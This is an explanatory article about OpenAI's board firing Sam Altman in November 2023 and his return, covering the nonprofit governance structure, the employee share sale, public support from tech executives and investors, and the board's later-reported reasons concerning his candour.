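# Silicon Valley executives and investors who publicly backed Sam Altman in November 2023

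## The firing and return of Sam Altman, 17 to 22 November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive and one of the founders. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the company announced that he would return, with a new board that included only one of the directors who had fired him. In between, almost all the staff threatened to leave, investors lobbied for his return, and some of the best-known people in Silicon Valley took his side.

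Executives and investors outside OpenAI who spoke or acted for Altman that week included Brian Chesky, co-founder and chief executive of the home-rental company Airbnb; Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel, who has backed young technology companies since the 1990s; Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011; and Marc Benioff, head of the business-software company Salesforce, who offered jobs to OpenAI's researchers that Monday. None of these men had a vote on OpenAI's board. Neither did Microsoft or the venture capital firms that held a stake in the company, because of OpenAI's legal structure.

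### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Its founding documents, which it sent to California's attorney general with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), provide for no stock and dedicate its property permanently to charitable purposes. The research needed far more computing power than the founders had planned for, and OpenAI had no shares to sell to pay for it. So in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money.

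OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Everyone who invested in it or worked for it signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, "benefits all of humanity".

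This changed the directors' duties. Directors of an ordinary company have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation of care and loyalty, to the company and its shareholders. In its charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI instead declares a primary fiduciary duty to humanity. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that drew lessons from the affair for other boards, thought that such language may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty in deciding to fire Altman, because they still had the usual duties of nonprofit directors. In any case, they had no obligation to put investors' returns first.

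The directors also had wide powers. Under the bylaws of January 2016, they were the organisation's only members, and only members could elect or remove a director. Each director had one vote and a majority decided. The board could dismiss any officer, including the chief executive, "with or without cause". A majority of the directors could also remove a fellow director by signing a written consent, without a meeting or advance notice. OpenAI had probably amended the bylaws by 2023, since they allowed no more than seven directors and the company listed eight in March 2019, but the majority rule seems to have survived. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* cited the 2016 bylaws for it at the time of the firing, and the law professor David Schizer reached the same view as an expert witness in Musk v. Altman, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed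 its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, brought that lawsuit against the company. It went to trial in April and May 2026 and made testimony and private messages about the firing public.

OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock in October 2025, and that the nonprofit still controls it. According to Schizer, firing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of the corporation's nonemployee directors.

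In 2023, OpenAI's investors had very little formal power over its board. Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, reported that Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital had bought their shares through tender offers, which are organised purchases from existing holders, and that none of them had a board seat. Mathews also found no sign of a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a particular executive leaves. Shareholders can normally vote directors out, but OpenAI's could not (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft, which had committed as much as $13 billion, had no seat either, but it owned the data centres on which OpenAI trained and ran all its models.

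The nonprofit's board had six members on the morning of 17 November. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a technology policy research centre. The "old board" here means the four directors who removed Altman: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

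### Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November, the old board voted to fire Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter summary of later reporting. That night Sutskever texted Altman to ask for a meeting the next day. According to Brockman's account, as retold by Tech Brew (2023), Altman joined a video call at noon Pacific time on Friday, found every director there except Brockman, and learned that he was being fired.

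In its public announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board wrote that a "deliberative review process" had led it to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It wrote that this had hindered it in its responsibilities and that it no longer had confidence in him. The board gave no examples, and its fuller reasons came out only later. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. He quit that evening, and several other senior people resigned too. Microsoft had learned of the firing about a minute before the public did, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023).

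On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, who was not a director, told staff in a memo that Altman had been fired over a "breakdown in communication", not malfeasance. Talks about reversing the decision had already begun. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) collected that weekend's reports. According to one, from the technology site The Verge, the directors had agreed in principle to resign and bring Altman back, then hesitated until a 5 p.m. deadline had passed. Meanwhile, Altman and Brockman were telling investors about a possible new company.

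Both men went to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate. Murati and other executives wanted them reinstated and the directors gone. During these days, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange became evidence in Musk v. Altman, and Fortune (2026) reported that it inspired many internet jokes.

The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* gives the fullest contemporary account of how Sunday ended. Murati told a director that she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman. The old board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, who had long argued for a more cautious approach to AI. Soon afterwards, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research unit.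 Both announcements came so late at night that timelines differ on whether to date them 19 or 20 November.

Shear promised to hire an independent investigator to look into the firing, but this did not calm the staff. On Monday 20 November they published a letter to the board, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the text when nearly 500 people had signed. The letter demanded that every current director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that Altman and Brockman get their jobs back. Taylor had been co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Hurd was a former Republican congressman who had sat on OpenAI's board until earlier that year. The signatories wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft's new unit, and would do so "imminently". Microsoft had assured them that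 it had jobs for them all.

The signatories also complained that the directors had never backed up their allegations in writing. They accused the board of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees, or 97 per cent, had signed the letter, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Murati and Sutskever both signed, although Sutskever was one of the directors whose resignation the letter demanded. In a post on X that morning, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in what the board had done and had never meant to harm OpenAI. His change of side left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner holding out. A person with knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that the three were, at that stage, ready to find out whether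 the staff would really leave.

Shortly after 10 p.m. in California on Tuesday 21 November, already Wednesday on the East Coast, OpenAI posted that it had reached an "agreement in principle" for Altman's return (404 Media, *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*). The new board had three members: Taylor as chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member kept from the old board. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and Altman and Brockman did not rejoin it. Shear, who had been CEO for about 72 hours, wrote that he was "deeply pleased" (Taylor, 2023, *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman’s replacement*).

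In messages to staff on 29 November, Altman and Taylor confirmed the new board, put Murati back in her old post and gave Microsoft a non-voting board observer. Altman thanked Chesky, Hurd, Taylor and Summers by name for putting "their lives on hold". The new board also promised an independent review of what had happened, and on 8 December Taylor announced that two lawyers from WilmerHale would conduct it.

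### The share sale

The firing interrupted a transaction that was about to make many of OpenAI's employees rich. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange and depended on occasional tender offers. One was in progress. Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner's venture firm, was leading a group of investors who would buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. OpenAI would issue no new shares, so the money would go to the sellers. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, put the amount at up to $1 billion and conceivably more, and reported that both employees and other investors could sell.

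The sale valued OpenAI at roughly three times its April 2023 valuation, which was about $28 billion according to the trade site HRKatha. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million in April could expect about $3 million for them in the sale, ignoring any dilution in between.

On 17 November the offer was in its final stages, but Thrive had not wired any funds. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that the parties had expected to complete the sale as soon as December. Thrive kept preparing the purchase on the assumption that Altman would return, a person with knowledge of the matter told the South China Morning Post, and his absence could put the plan at risk. An employee deciding on Monday whether to sign the letter therefore had a possible payout that might depend on Altman's return.

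Investors also had a financial stake in the outcome. A second tender offer, planned for early 2024, would have let early backers sell some of their shares. In the week before Altman was fired, sellers had been privately offering blocks of OpenAI stock at prices that valued the company at more than $100 billion. That trading stopped on the day he was fired, with hundreds of millions of dollars of deals still pending. Some investors then considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero. This would have made it harder for the company to raise more money, and it looked like a way to press the directors to resign.

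The sale resumed after Altman returned, and employees got an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to take part. In mid-February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the deal had closed at the valuation Thrive and the others had offered before the firing.

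## What Altman's supporters said

The first messages of support appeared on X within hours of Altman's firing on Friday 17 November 2023. The board had given the public only one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid".

### The statements

Chesky quickly took Altman's side and kept posting all weekend. On Friday he wrote that Altman and Brockman "have my full support" and that they and the rest of the OpenAI team "deserve better", in a post that NDTV's *A Hero Of Mine* (2023) printed in full. In another post that day, according to Fortune, he called Altman "one of the best founders of his generation". On Sunday he wrote that he was proud of the two men and that they had responded to "tremendous pressure" with "grace and love". Skift, a travel-industry news site, reported that he also reposted Altman's messages, one with a heart emoji. He didn't say in these posts what he wanted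 the directors to do.

Conway was angrier. Late on Friday he called the firing "a Board coup that we have not seen the likes of since 1985", the year Steve Jobs left Apple. He said it was "shocking", "irresponsible", and unfair to Altman, Brockman and "all the builders in OpenAI", but he did not ask the directors for anything. Chesky shared the post with his followers, and Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023) quoted it the next day in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*.

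Schmidt praised Altman but didn't call for his return. "Sam Altman is a hero of mine," he began, and he credited Altman with having built a company "from nothing to $90 Billion in value". He thanked Altman and added, "I can't wait to see what he does next." Schmidt and Tobi Lutke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, both seem to have assumed that Altman's time at OpenAI was over. Lutke was "sad to see him move on".

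Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, posted less than 48 hours after the firing, according to CoinGape's *Coinbase CEO to OpenAI Board*. He wrote that if this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "just torched $80B of value" and investors would sue. EA is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and part of it works on catastrophic risk from AI. A "decel" is someone who wants AI development to slow down. The board had not given the motive Armstrong suggested. He advised every talented employee to quit and join whatever Altman and Brockman started next. Blockchain Tipsheet's *Coinbase CEO Armstrong On OpenAI Drama; FDIC’s Gruenberg Under Pressure* quoted his advice at greater length, including that the new company should "skip the woke non-profit board" and "maintain founder control".

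Benioff advertised jobs to OpenAI's researchers on Monday 20 November, after nearly all the company's staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, Bloomberg's *Benioff Woos OpenAI Staff to Salesforce With Offer to Match Pay* (2023) reported. Salesforce would match the "full cash & equity OTE" (on-target earnings, or salary plus expected bonus) of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned and would immediately join its AI research team. In the same post, quoted in ITPro's *Salesforce looks to poach outbound OpenAI staff with "full cash" compensation offer*, Benioff boasted about how many transactions Salesforce's AI platform, Einstein, had handled that week. In a second post, he extended the offer to any OpenAI employee whose US visa might be affected. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, reported that Salesforce already had four jobs and two internships open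 in AI research, and treated Benioff and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as competitors for the same people.

Benioff's offer therefore should not be counted as a plea for Altman. If many researchers had accepted it, OpenAI would have been weaker whoever ran it, and Altman would have had fewer people to take to Microsoft. Few seem to have been tempted, at least in public. Benzinga, citing Business Insider, reported that Boris Power, OpenAI's head of applied research, and the researcher Tony Wu openly turned him down. Benioff also wrote to Steven Heidel, an OpenAI employee, and promised him access to Slack, Salesforce's messaging service, if he joined. The most popular applicant claimed to be OpenAI's janitor and collected more than 2,200 likes in about ten hours. It is unknown how many people emailed Benioff privately.

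Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, is often listed among Altman's admirers. The day after the firing, Fortune (2023) quoted praise from Graham's 2014 announcement that Altman would take over as Y Combinator's president. Graham called Altman "one of the smartest people I know" and wrote that Altman understood start-ups perhaps better than anyone, including Graham himself. Because this praise predates the firing by nine years, it doesn't show what Graham thought of the board's decision.

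In the statements that the press quoted, none of these men explicitly asked the board to reinstate Altman. OpenAI's employees made that demand, and so did its investors, according to reports that weekend. The wider reaction on X was less restrained. In *OpenAI*, a compilation of the weekend's known facts, the blogger thezvi found that nearly everyone in venture capital, technology and finance who posted about the firing condemned it and wanted Altman either to return or to start a new company and take the staff with him.

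### The case against the board

The posts were short and mostly emotional, but they had a serious argument behind them. The board had made a grave accusation in a single sentence, without giving an example, and OpenAI's own chief operating officer had then ruled out malfeasance. Anyone deciding whom to believe that Saturday had only that sentence to weigh against Altman's public record.

The directors had put a thriving company in danger. They had only an interim successor and had barely warned Microsoft, and they soon risked losing both the share sale and most of the staff. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7 per cent after the announcement, which Fortune calculated took nearly $47 billion off its market value, but they had recovered by Monday morning.

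The supporters also had reason to think the board had treated Altman and Brockman badly. Altman had presented OpenAI's new products at its first developer conference less than two weeks before the board fired him, and the directors had excluded Brockman, their chairman, from the meeting.

Some people who didn't share the supporters' outlook agreed with part of this. When someone asked Sutskever whether "backroom removals" were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded "a not ideal element to it". Thezvi, who takes the danger from advanced AI very seriously, called the attempted removal "massively botched". He thought the directors either had good reasons and needed to share them, or had no good reasons. He said others who worried about AI destroying humanity mostly thought the board had handled its decisions and communications terribly, though they also pointed out that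 OpenAI's founders had designed its structure for exactly this kind of situation.

The argument is hard to answer as a criticism of how the directors removed Altman, but much weaker as a case that he should have stayed. The supporters knew no more about the board's reasons than the public did, and the directors' silence did not show that those reasons were bad. A lack of candour towards directors is also a kind of misconduct, even without fraud, because a board can't supervise a chief executive if it can't trust what he says. The supporters should therefore have complained that the board gave no particulars, rather than that it had accused Altman of nothing.

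The figures Armstrong and Schmidt gave in their posts, $80 billion and $90 billion, matched the range of prices that investors had been discussing for the share sale. The board had certainly endangered a deal in that range, but the sale was unfinished and nobody had yet paid those prices.

### Was it a coup?

A coup is normally a seizure of power by people who have no right to it. The old board had the right to dismiss Altman, because OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove the chief executive, and four of the six voted to do so. Altman had no equity in OpenAI, so he couldn't outvote them as a shareholder. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) contrasted this with Meta, which can't fire Mark Zuckerberg because he controls it through his shares.

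Sutskever answered the charge when asked about it that weekend. He said he could understand why people chose the word, but he disagreed: "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit." On Monday he apologized for the harm to OpenAI, but he didn't say that the directors had exceeded their powers.

The word "coup" fits the secrecy of the removal. The directors planned it without telling the chairman, told Murati the night before, and presented everyone else with a finished decision. People often use "boardroom coup" loosely for any sudden removal, and in that sense Conway was right. But "coup" also suggests that Altman was the legitimate ruler and the directors were usurpers, even though OpenAI's founders had set up the board specifically so that it could overrule him.

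Some observers thought Altman had started the struggle for control before the board fired him. Willison (2023) reproduced a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern about Altman's attempt to push Toner off the board over a paper she had co-written. Gwern argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint loyal directors and make the majority permanent. But with five directors left, Altman and Brockman would have needed Sutskever's vote to outnumber D'Angelo and McCauley. Sutskever voted to fire Altman, so the majority was less secure than Gwern implied. Still, if Altman expected Sutskever's support, the other directors had a reason to act quickly and without warning him, which makes the secrecy look less like simple incompetence.

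The nonprofit's duty matters most to Armstrong's objection, which was about money. In an ordinary company, directors who wiped out most of its value for no stated reason could expect trouble from shareholders. OpenAI's investors had agreed that the mission came first, so losing $80 billion would not in itself have breached the board's duty to them. A more careful supporter could have made a better argument that didn't depend on anyone's shares. The directors still owed the nonprofit a duty of care, and it was reckless to risk losing OpenAI's staff without a plan, because OpenAI could do little to make AI benefit humanity without them.

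### Apple in 1985

Conway's comparison with Jobs was popular that weekend. Jobs founded Apple with Steve Wozniak in 1976. By 1985 he was running it with John Sculley, whom he had recruited from Pepsi, and the two were at odds. Jobs was brilliant and demanding, and one early board member called him "uncontrollable". After disappointing sales of the Lisa and Macintosh computers, Jobs and Sculley took their disagreement to the board, which sided with Sculley. Jobs left, and Lichtenberg and Ivanova note that people still disagree about whether he quit or was fired. He founded another computer company, Next, and returned when Apple bought it in 1997.

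Altman and Jobs were both founders who had become the public face of a new industry, and both fell out with directors who could side against them. But Apple's board was settling an open quarrel between two executives at a company with disappointing sales, whereas OpenAI's directors kept their dispute secret and removed Altman when the business was doing extremely well. The Bloomberg writer Ashlee Vance adjusted the analogy to account for OpenAI's success, comparing Altman's removal to firing Jobs "after the iPhone has become the best selling computer in history".

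That version makes the decision look even more foolish only if commercial success is the right test. Apple's directors worked for shareholders, who could reasonably judge them by sales and profits. OpenAI's directors had to consider whether the company was developing AI safely and for everyone's benefit, and a chief executive could sell products very well while making that harder. The analogy also relies heavily on hindsight. Jobs became a warning to boards because of what he did after 1997, which nobody could have known in 1985, and his later success is not evidence of whether Altman had been honest with his directors.

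### Friends, neighbours and competitors

Several of the men who praised Altman were not neutral observers. Chesky was the closest to him. In May 2023 he told Skift that he was "very close" to Altman and talked to him every day, and he described Altman as one of his first mentors in San Francisco. Airbnb was originally the first partner for OpenAI's plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other companies' services. Chesky sent engineers to help build them, but then kept Airbnb out of the launch because he thought the interface was wrong. During the weekend of the firing, a source told Skift that Chesky might get a seat on OpenAI's board if Altman returned. That gave him a possible interest in the result, though it doesn't prove a selfish motive, since he was already a close friend.

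Chesky's friendship with Altman probably dates from 2007 at the earliest. Chesky arrived in San Francisco that year, according to Skift, and he and his co-founders applied to Y Combinator in late 2008. Dina (2026), in *Chesky plans AI lab, entering competition with Altman's OpenAI*, wrote that the two met through Y Combinator in 2006, but that can't be right, since Airbnb did not exist then.

Benioff knew Altman socially, and his company, Salesforce, had a competing product. *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff talks up A.I. ambitions* (Robison, 2023) reports that, on a May 2023 call with financial analysts about Salesforce's results, Benioff described dinner at the house of "my neighbor Sam Altman". Altman had fetched his laptop to demonstrate some new technology, and Benioff noticed that the only application Altman was using was Slack, which Salesforce owns. The article also mentions that Salesforce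 had just launched its own generative AI tool, Einstein GPT. Six months after the call, Benioff was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers.

Within days of the firing, the Washington Post reported that Altman had not simply stepped down from Y Combinator in 2019. Three people familiar with the matter said Graham had flown from Britain to San Francisco to remove him in person, according to Futurism's summary, *It Is Happening Again*. One insider complained of a "school of loose management" in which Altman put his own interests first. Graham later disputed that he had fired Altman. If the Post's sources were right, one of Altman's most important patrons had once made a similar decision to the board's, but the dispute makes this too uncertain to rely on heavily.

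The other three had looser connections. Schmidt had run Google, which competes with OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft. Conway built his career investing in founders, and Armstrong still runs the company he founded, so both had professional reasons to dislike the idea of a board dismissing a successful founder overnight. That may help explain why Conway wrote about "builders" and Armstrong about "founder control", although neither man needed a personal stake to hold those views.

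### After Altman's return

Schmidt went further soon after Altman won. At a conference held by the news site Axios, he summed up the affair as "The board tries to fire Sam. Sam fires the board." He made the Apple comparison himself: "Don't fire a Steve Jobs." He thought the directors should have worked things out with Altman and learned all they needed to know from the staff revolt. "How much more feedback do you need in your 360 about the CEO?" he asked, referring to reviews of a manager by colleagues at every level.

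The revolt showed that employees wanted Altman back, but it was a poor test of the board's complaint. Most employees were in no position to know whether he had been candid with the directors, and many stood to gain from a share sale that might depend on him. Schmidt also took AI risk seriously. At the same event, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO likens OpenAI's Sam Altman to Apple's Steve Jobs*, he said that the restrictions AI companies had in place "aren't enough" to stop AI from developing capabilities that could endanger humanity within a decade. He apparently saw no contradiction between wanting stronger safeguards and thinking the board was wrong to fire Altman.

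Chesky has since become a potential competitor. In June 2026, journalists reported that he planned to back his own AI lab, separate from Airbnb. A source close to Airbnb told Schaal (2026), in *Airbnb's Brian Chesky Is Creating an AI Lab*, that the project was at an early stage and that Chesky didn't intend to be its chief executive. He was considering a focus on "user interaction and design". Dina presented the plan as a sign that leading founders no longer trusted the big AI labs to build what they needed, and emphasized that Chesky had helped Altman return to power.

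Chesky can think that OpenAI's products leave room for something better and still believe that the board treated Altman unfairly in 2023, so starting a rival lab does not retract his support. His interest in design also predates the firing. He had kept Airbnb out of OpenAI's plugins because of the interface while he and Altman were talking every day. More recently, he has complained that too few companies make AI for ordinary consumers. *The consumer AI gap* (Constantin, 2026) reported Chesky's count that 159 of 175 Y Combinator start-ups were selling to businesses, and noted that Chesky sits on Y Combinator's board. His complaint is about the whole industry's products and has little to do with Altman's honesty.

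By November 2026, the lab appeared in Airbnb's accounts. Chesky founded and controls it, and it had paid Airbnb $7.1 million for intellectual property and expenses, according to the company filing described in *Airbnb can buy into Chesky’s AI lab as revenue grows 19%* (Dina, 2026). Airbnb may invest in the lab's future funding rounds and use some of its technology. Airbnb's chief technology officer, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who used to lead generative AI at Meta, also works for the lab and owns part of it. The filing does not give the lab's name or product. According to The Information's *Airbnb Reveals New Details of Chesky’s Secretive AI Startup*, Chesky has funded the lab himself so far and plans to continue.

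## The board's reasons and the dispute over AI safety

Altman's supporters and the old board's defenders disagree about whether fear of AI drove the directors and whether they had good grounds for firing him. These disputes are easy to confuse, but a person can take the danger from AI seriously and think the directors had too weak a case against Altman. Even people who consider the danger a fantasy can believe that a chief executive must not mislead his board.

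### Where the safety explanation came from

Most of the supporters' posts did not mention safety. Chesky and Conway wrote about how the board had treated Altman, Schmidt about what he had built, and Benioff about jobs. Vinod Khosla, whose firm Khosla Ventures had invested in OpenAI, also left safety out at first. He posted that the firm wanted Altman back at OpenAI "but will back him in whatever he does next", according to a news report copied to the Nexa mailing list. Armstrong was the exception, guessing at an "EA, decel, AI safety coup".

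Fortune (2023) reported that by Saturday, anonymous sources had told Bloomberg that AI safety was central to the dispute. They said Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how quickly to commercialize generative AI and how to reduce possible harm to the public. The report on the Nexa list described the other remaining directors as closer to the movement against existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity, than to the work of scaling a business. The directors gave no public account that confirmed or corrected these reports.

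### Khosla's article

After the weekend, Khosla blamed effective altruism at length in an opinion article for The Information, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He introduced himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, so readers knew he had money at stake.

He began with his existing view that the wrong board can damage a company. He wrote that "fancy titles", such as Toner's at Georgetown, can give people a false sense that they understand how entrepreneurs innovate. He accused the directors of making a "religion" of effective altruism and misapplying it. He thought this could have delayed enormous benefits from AI, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

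Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI* reprinted part of the article, including Khosla's reasoning. Khosla thought that the best companies follow their founders' vision. He admitted that some founders abuse their position, but argued that "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones". He compared AI to the steam engine, saying that AI would multiply human expertise as engines had multiplied muscle power. He considered the risk of sentient AI destroying the world vanishingly small, like that of an asteroid strike, and worried much more about a technologically superior China, cyberwar, and AI that manipulates voters. Three weeks later, Robison (2023) reported his view that the existential risk from sentient AI was not worthy of conversation.

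If Khosla is right about the odds, a board that held back useful AI for fear of extinction would do great harm for almost no gain. But this counts against the old board only if the directors fired Altman out of that fear, and Khosla gave no evidence that they did. His view of founders isn't evidence either, because even if founders are good for companies on average, a board has to judge the one it has. A director could also accept Khosla's ranking of risks and still want truthful reports about safety reviews, since a review before release might catch some of the dangers Khosla took most seriously.

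### What the directors had on Altman

Toner gave her first long account of the firing in May 2024, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. By her account, the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Altman had also not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, she said, although he constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She added that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked or what needed to change.

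She also said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper that seemed to favour OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. She said he could explain away any single incident, but eventually all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, interviewed dozens of insiders for a book about Altman and published an excerpt in 2025. Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that the trouble began in the summer of 2023, when a director learned by chance that the Startup Fund was not paying out to its intended investors. The board took months to find out that Altman owned the fund. He said this was temporary and for tax reasons.

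Sutskever then called Toner and suggested she talk to Murati, who told her about Altman's management. Murati said that Altman had spent weeks bringing someone from human resources to his private meetings with her, and had stopped only when she agreed to keep some matters from the directors. Sutskever collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad behaviour, many backed by screenshots from Murati's Slack, and he and Murati sent the directors long PDF files. The other directors told Sutskever they had worried he was a spy sent to test their loyalty.

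Hagey's findings about safety are more specific than Toner's interview. thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, went through them point by point:

- Altman claimed that the joint safety board, which reviewed new models before release, had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model. Toner found that it had approved only one.
- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.
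- Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had excused a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from the safety board's review. The head lawyer denied having said this.

Hagey also reported that Altman tried to remove Toner by telling Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave because of her paper, though McCauley had not said this. Thezvi, who has long thought that Altman deserved to be fired, considers this lie sufficient grounds by itself. That view is reasonable if Hagey's account is accurate, because Altman would have set directors against each other with an invented opinion.

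Several of these people testified under oath at the trial in 2026. Murati said Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). She also complained that he said one thing to one person "and completely the opposite to another person", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune. McCauley described "buckets of concerns" and "repeated crisis events", and said others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

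Altman denied it. He said in court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

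The accounts against Altman agree, but they aren't fully independent. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, and Hagey probably interviewed some of the same people who later testified. Murati's evidence is the most valuable because she signed the employee letter demanding Altman's return, so she was not justifying her own actions that week. However, she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. The GPT-4 Turbo incident has the best support, with a screenshot, the lawyer's denial and sworn testimony. The failure to tell the board about ChatGPT is easier to excuse, because OpenAI released it as a research preview and few people expected it to become so popular.

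### Why the board said so little

Before the firing, the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers about their plan. Toner said they were sure that as soon as Altman suspected anything, he would do everything in his power to undermine them and stop the vote.

Much of the board's evidence came from Murati, and according to Hagey, the directors felt they couldn't reveal this after they fired Altman. They also didn't explain their reasons to Murati, even while asking her to run the company. Thezvi, who otherwise sides with the board, sees no excuse for that. Toner later stayed silent, on advice, while the WilmerHale review was under way.

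Protecting Murati was a good reason to withhold her screenshots, but not to withhold everything. The directors had found out about the Startup Fund without her, and Sutskever and McCauley knew firsthand what Altman had said about McCauley. Sharing even one of these examples on Friday would have given employees and investors something to weigh against Altman's record.

Other people explained the firing in the board's place. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them about "an evil coup". Toner said people at the company heard that either Altman would return immediately with a board of his choosing or OpenAI would be destroyed. She said some employees had also seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to oppose him.

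The story about effective altruists had been going around before the firing. Hagey's excerpt opens with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman that "the EAs" had taken over OpenAI and that "the safety people" would destroy it. Thezvi thinks Altman's allies later spread this false explanation to discredit the board. Some of them may have, but outsiders who knew about the directors' interests and had no other explanation could easily have come up with it themselves.

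A few people asked for patience while the outcome was still open. Newcomer's *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time* argued that a nonprofit board was supposed to be able to frustrate investors, and that Altman had cited OpenAI's nonprofit control to Congress as a reason to trust the company. Newcomer's sources said that some directors felt unable to oversee OpenAI because they couldn't believe what Altman told them. Toner said almost exactly the same thing six months later. The article also pointed to Altman's earlier breakups with Musk, Y Combinator and the OpenAI employees who left to found Anthropic.

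Newcomer still criticized the board's "bungled" communication and warned that the firing could backfire by giving Altman more power over the future of AI if he took the staff to a new company. Newcomer also reported that private opinion of Altman in Silicon Valley was more mixed than the public support suggested.

The board's defenders grew angrier after it lost. The Scientific American opinion article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blamed "a conspiracy of extremely rich people" and named Khosla among them. It also claimed that OpenAI had been forced to oust its entire board, but D'Angelo stayed. Toner has been calmer, telling 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, that the directors made "hundreds of small decisions" that weekend and that she basically stands behind the big ones.

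### Speed and trust

People close to the events denied early on that the firing was about safety. In his Saturday memo, Lightcap ruled out malfeasance and anything to do with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices as reasons. When Shear took over as interim chief executive, he posted on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He added that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

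Both men wanted to calm a company in crisis, and neither had taken part in the vote. But Shear had long argued for slowing AI down, so a safety motive probably would not have embarrassed him. His statement is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the directors wanted to stop OpenAI from selling its products.

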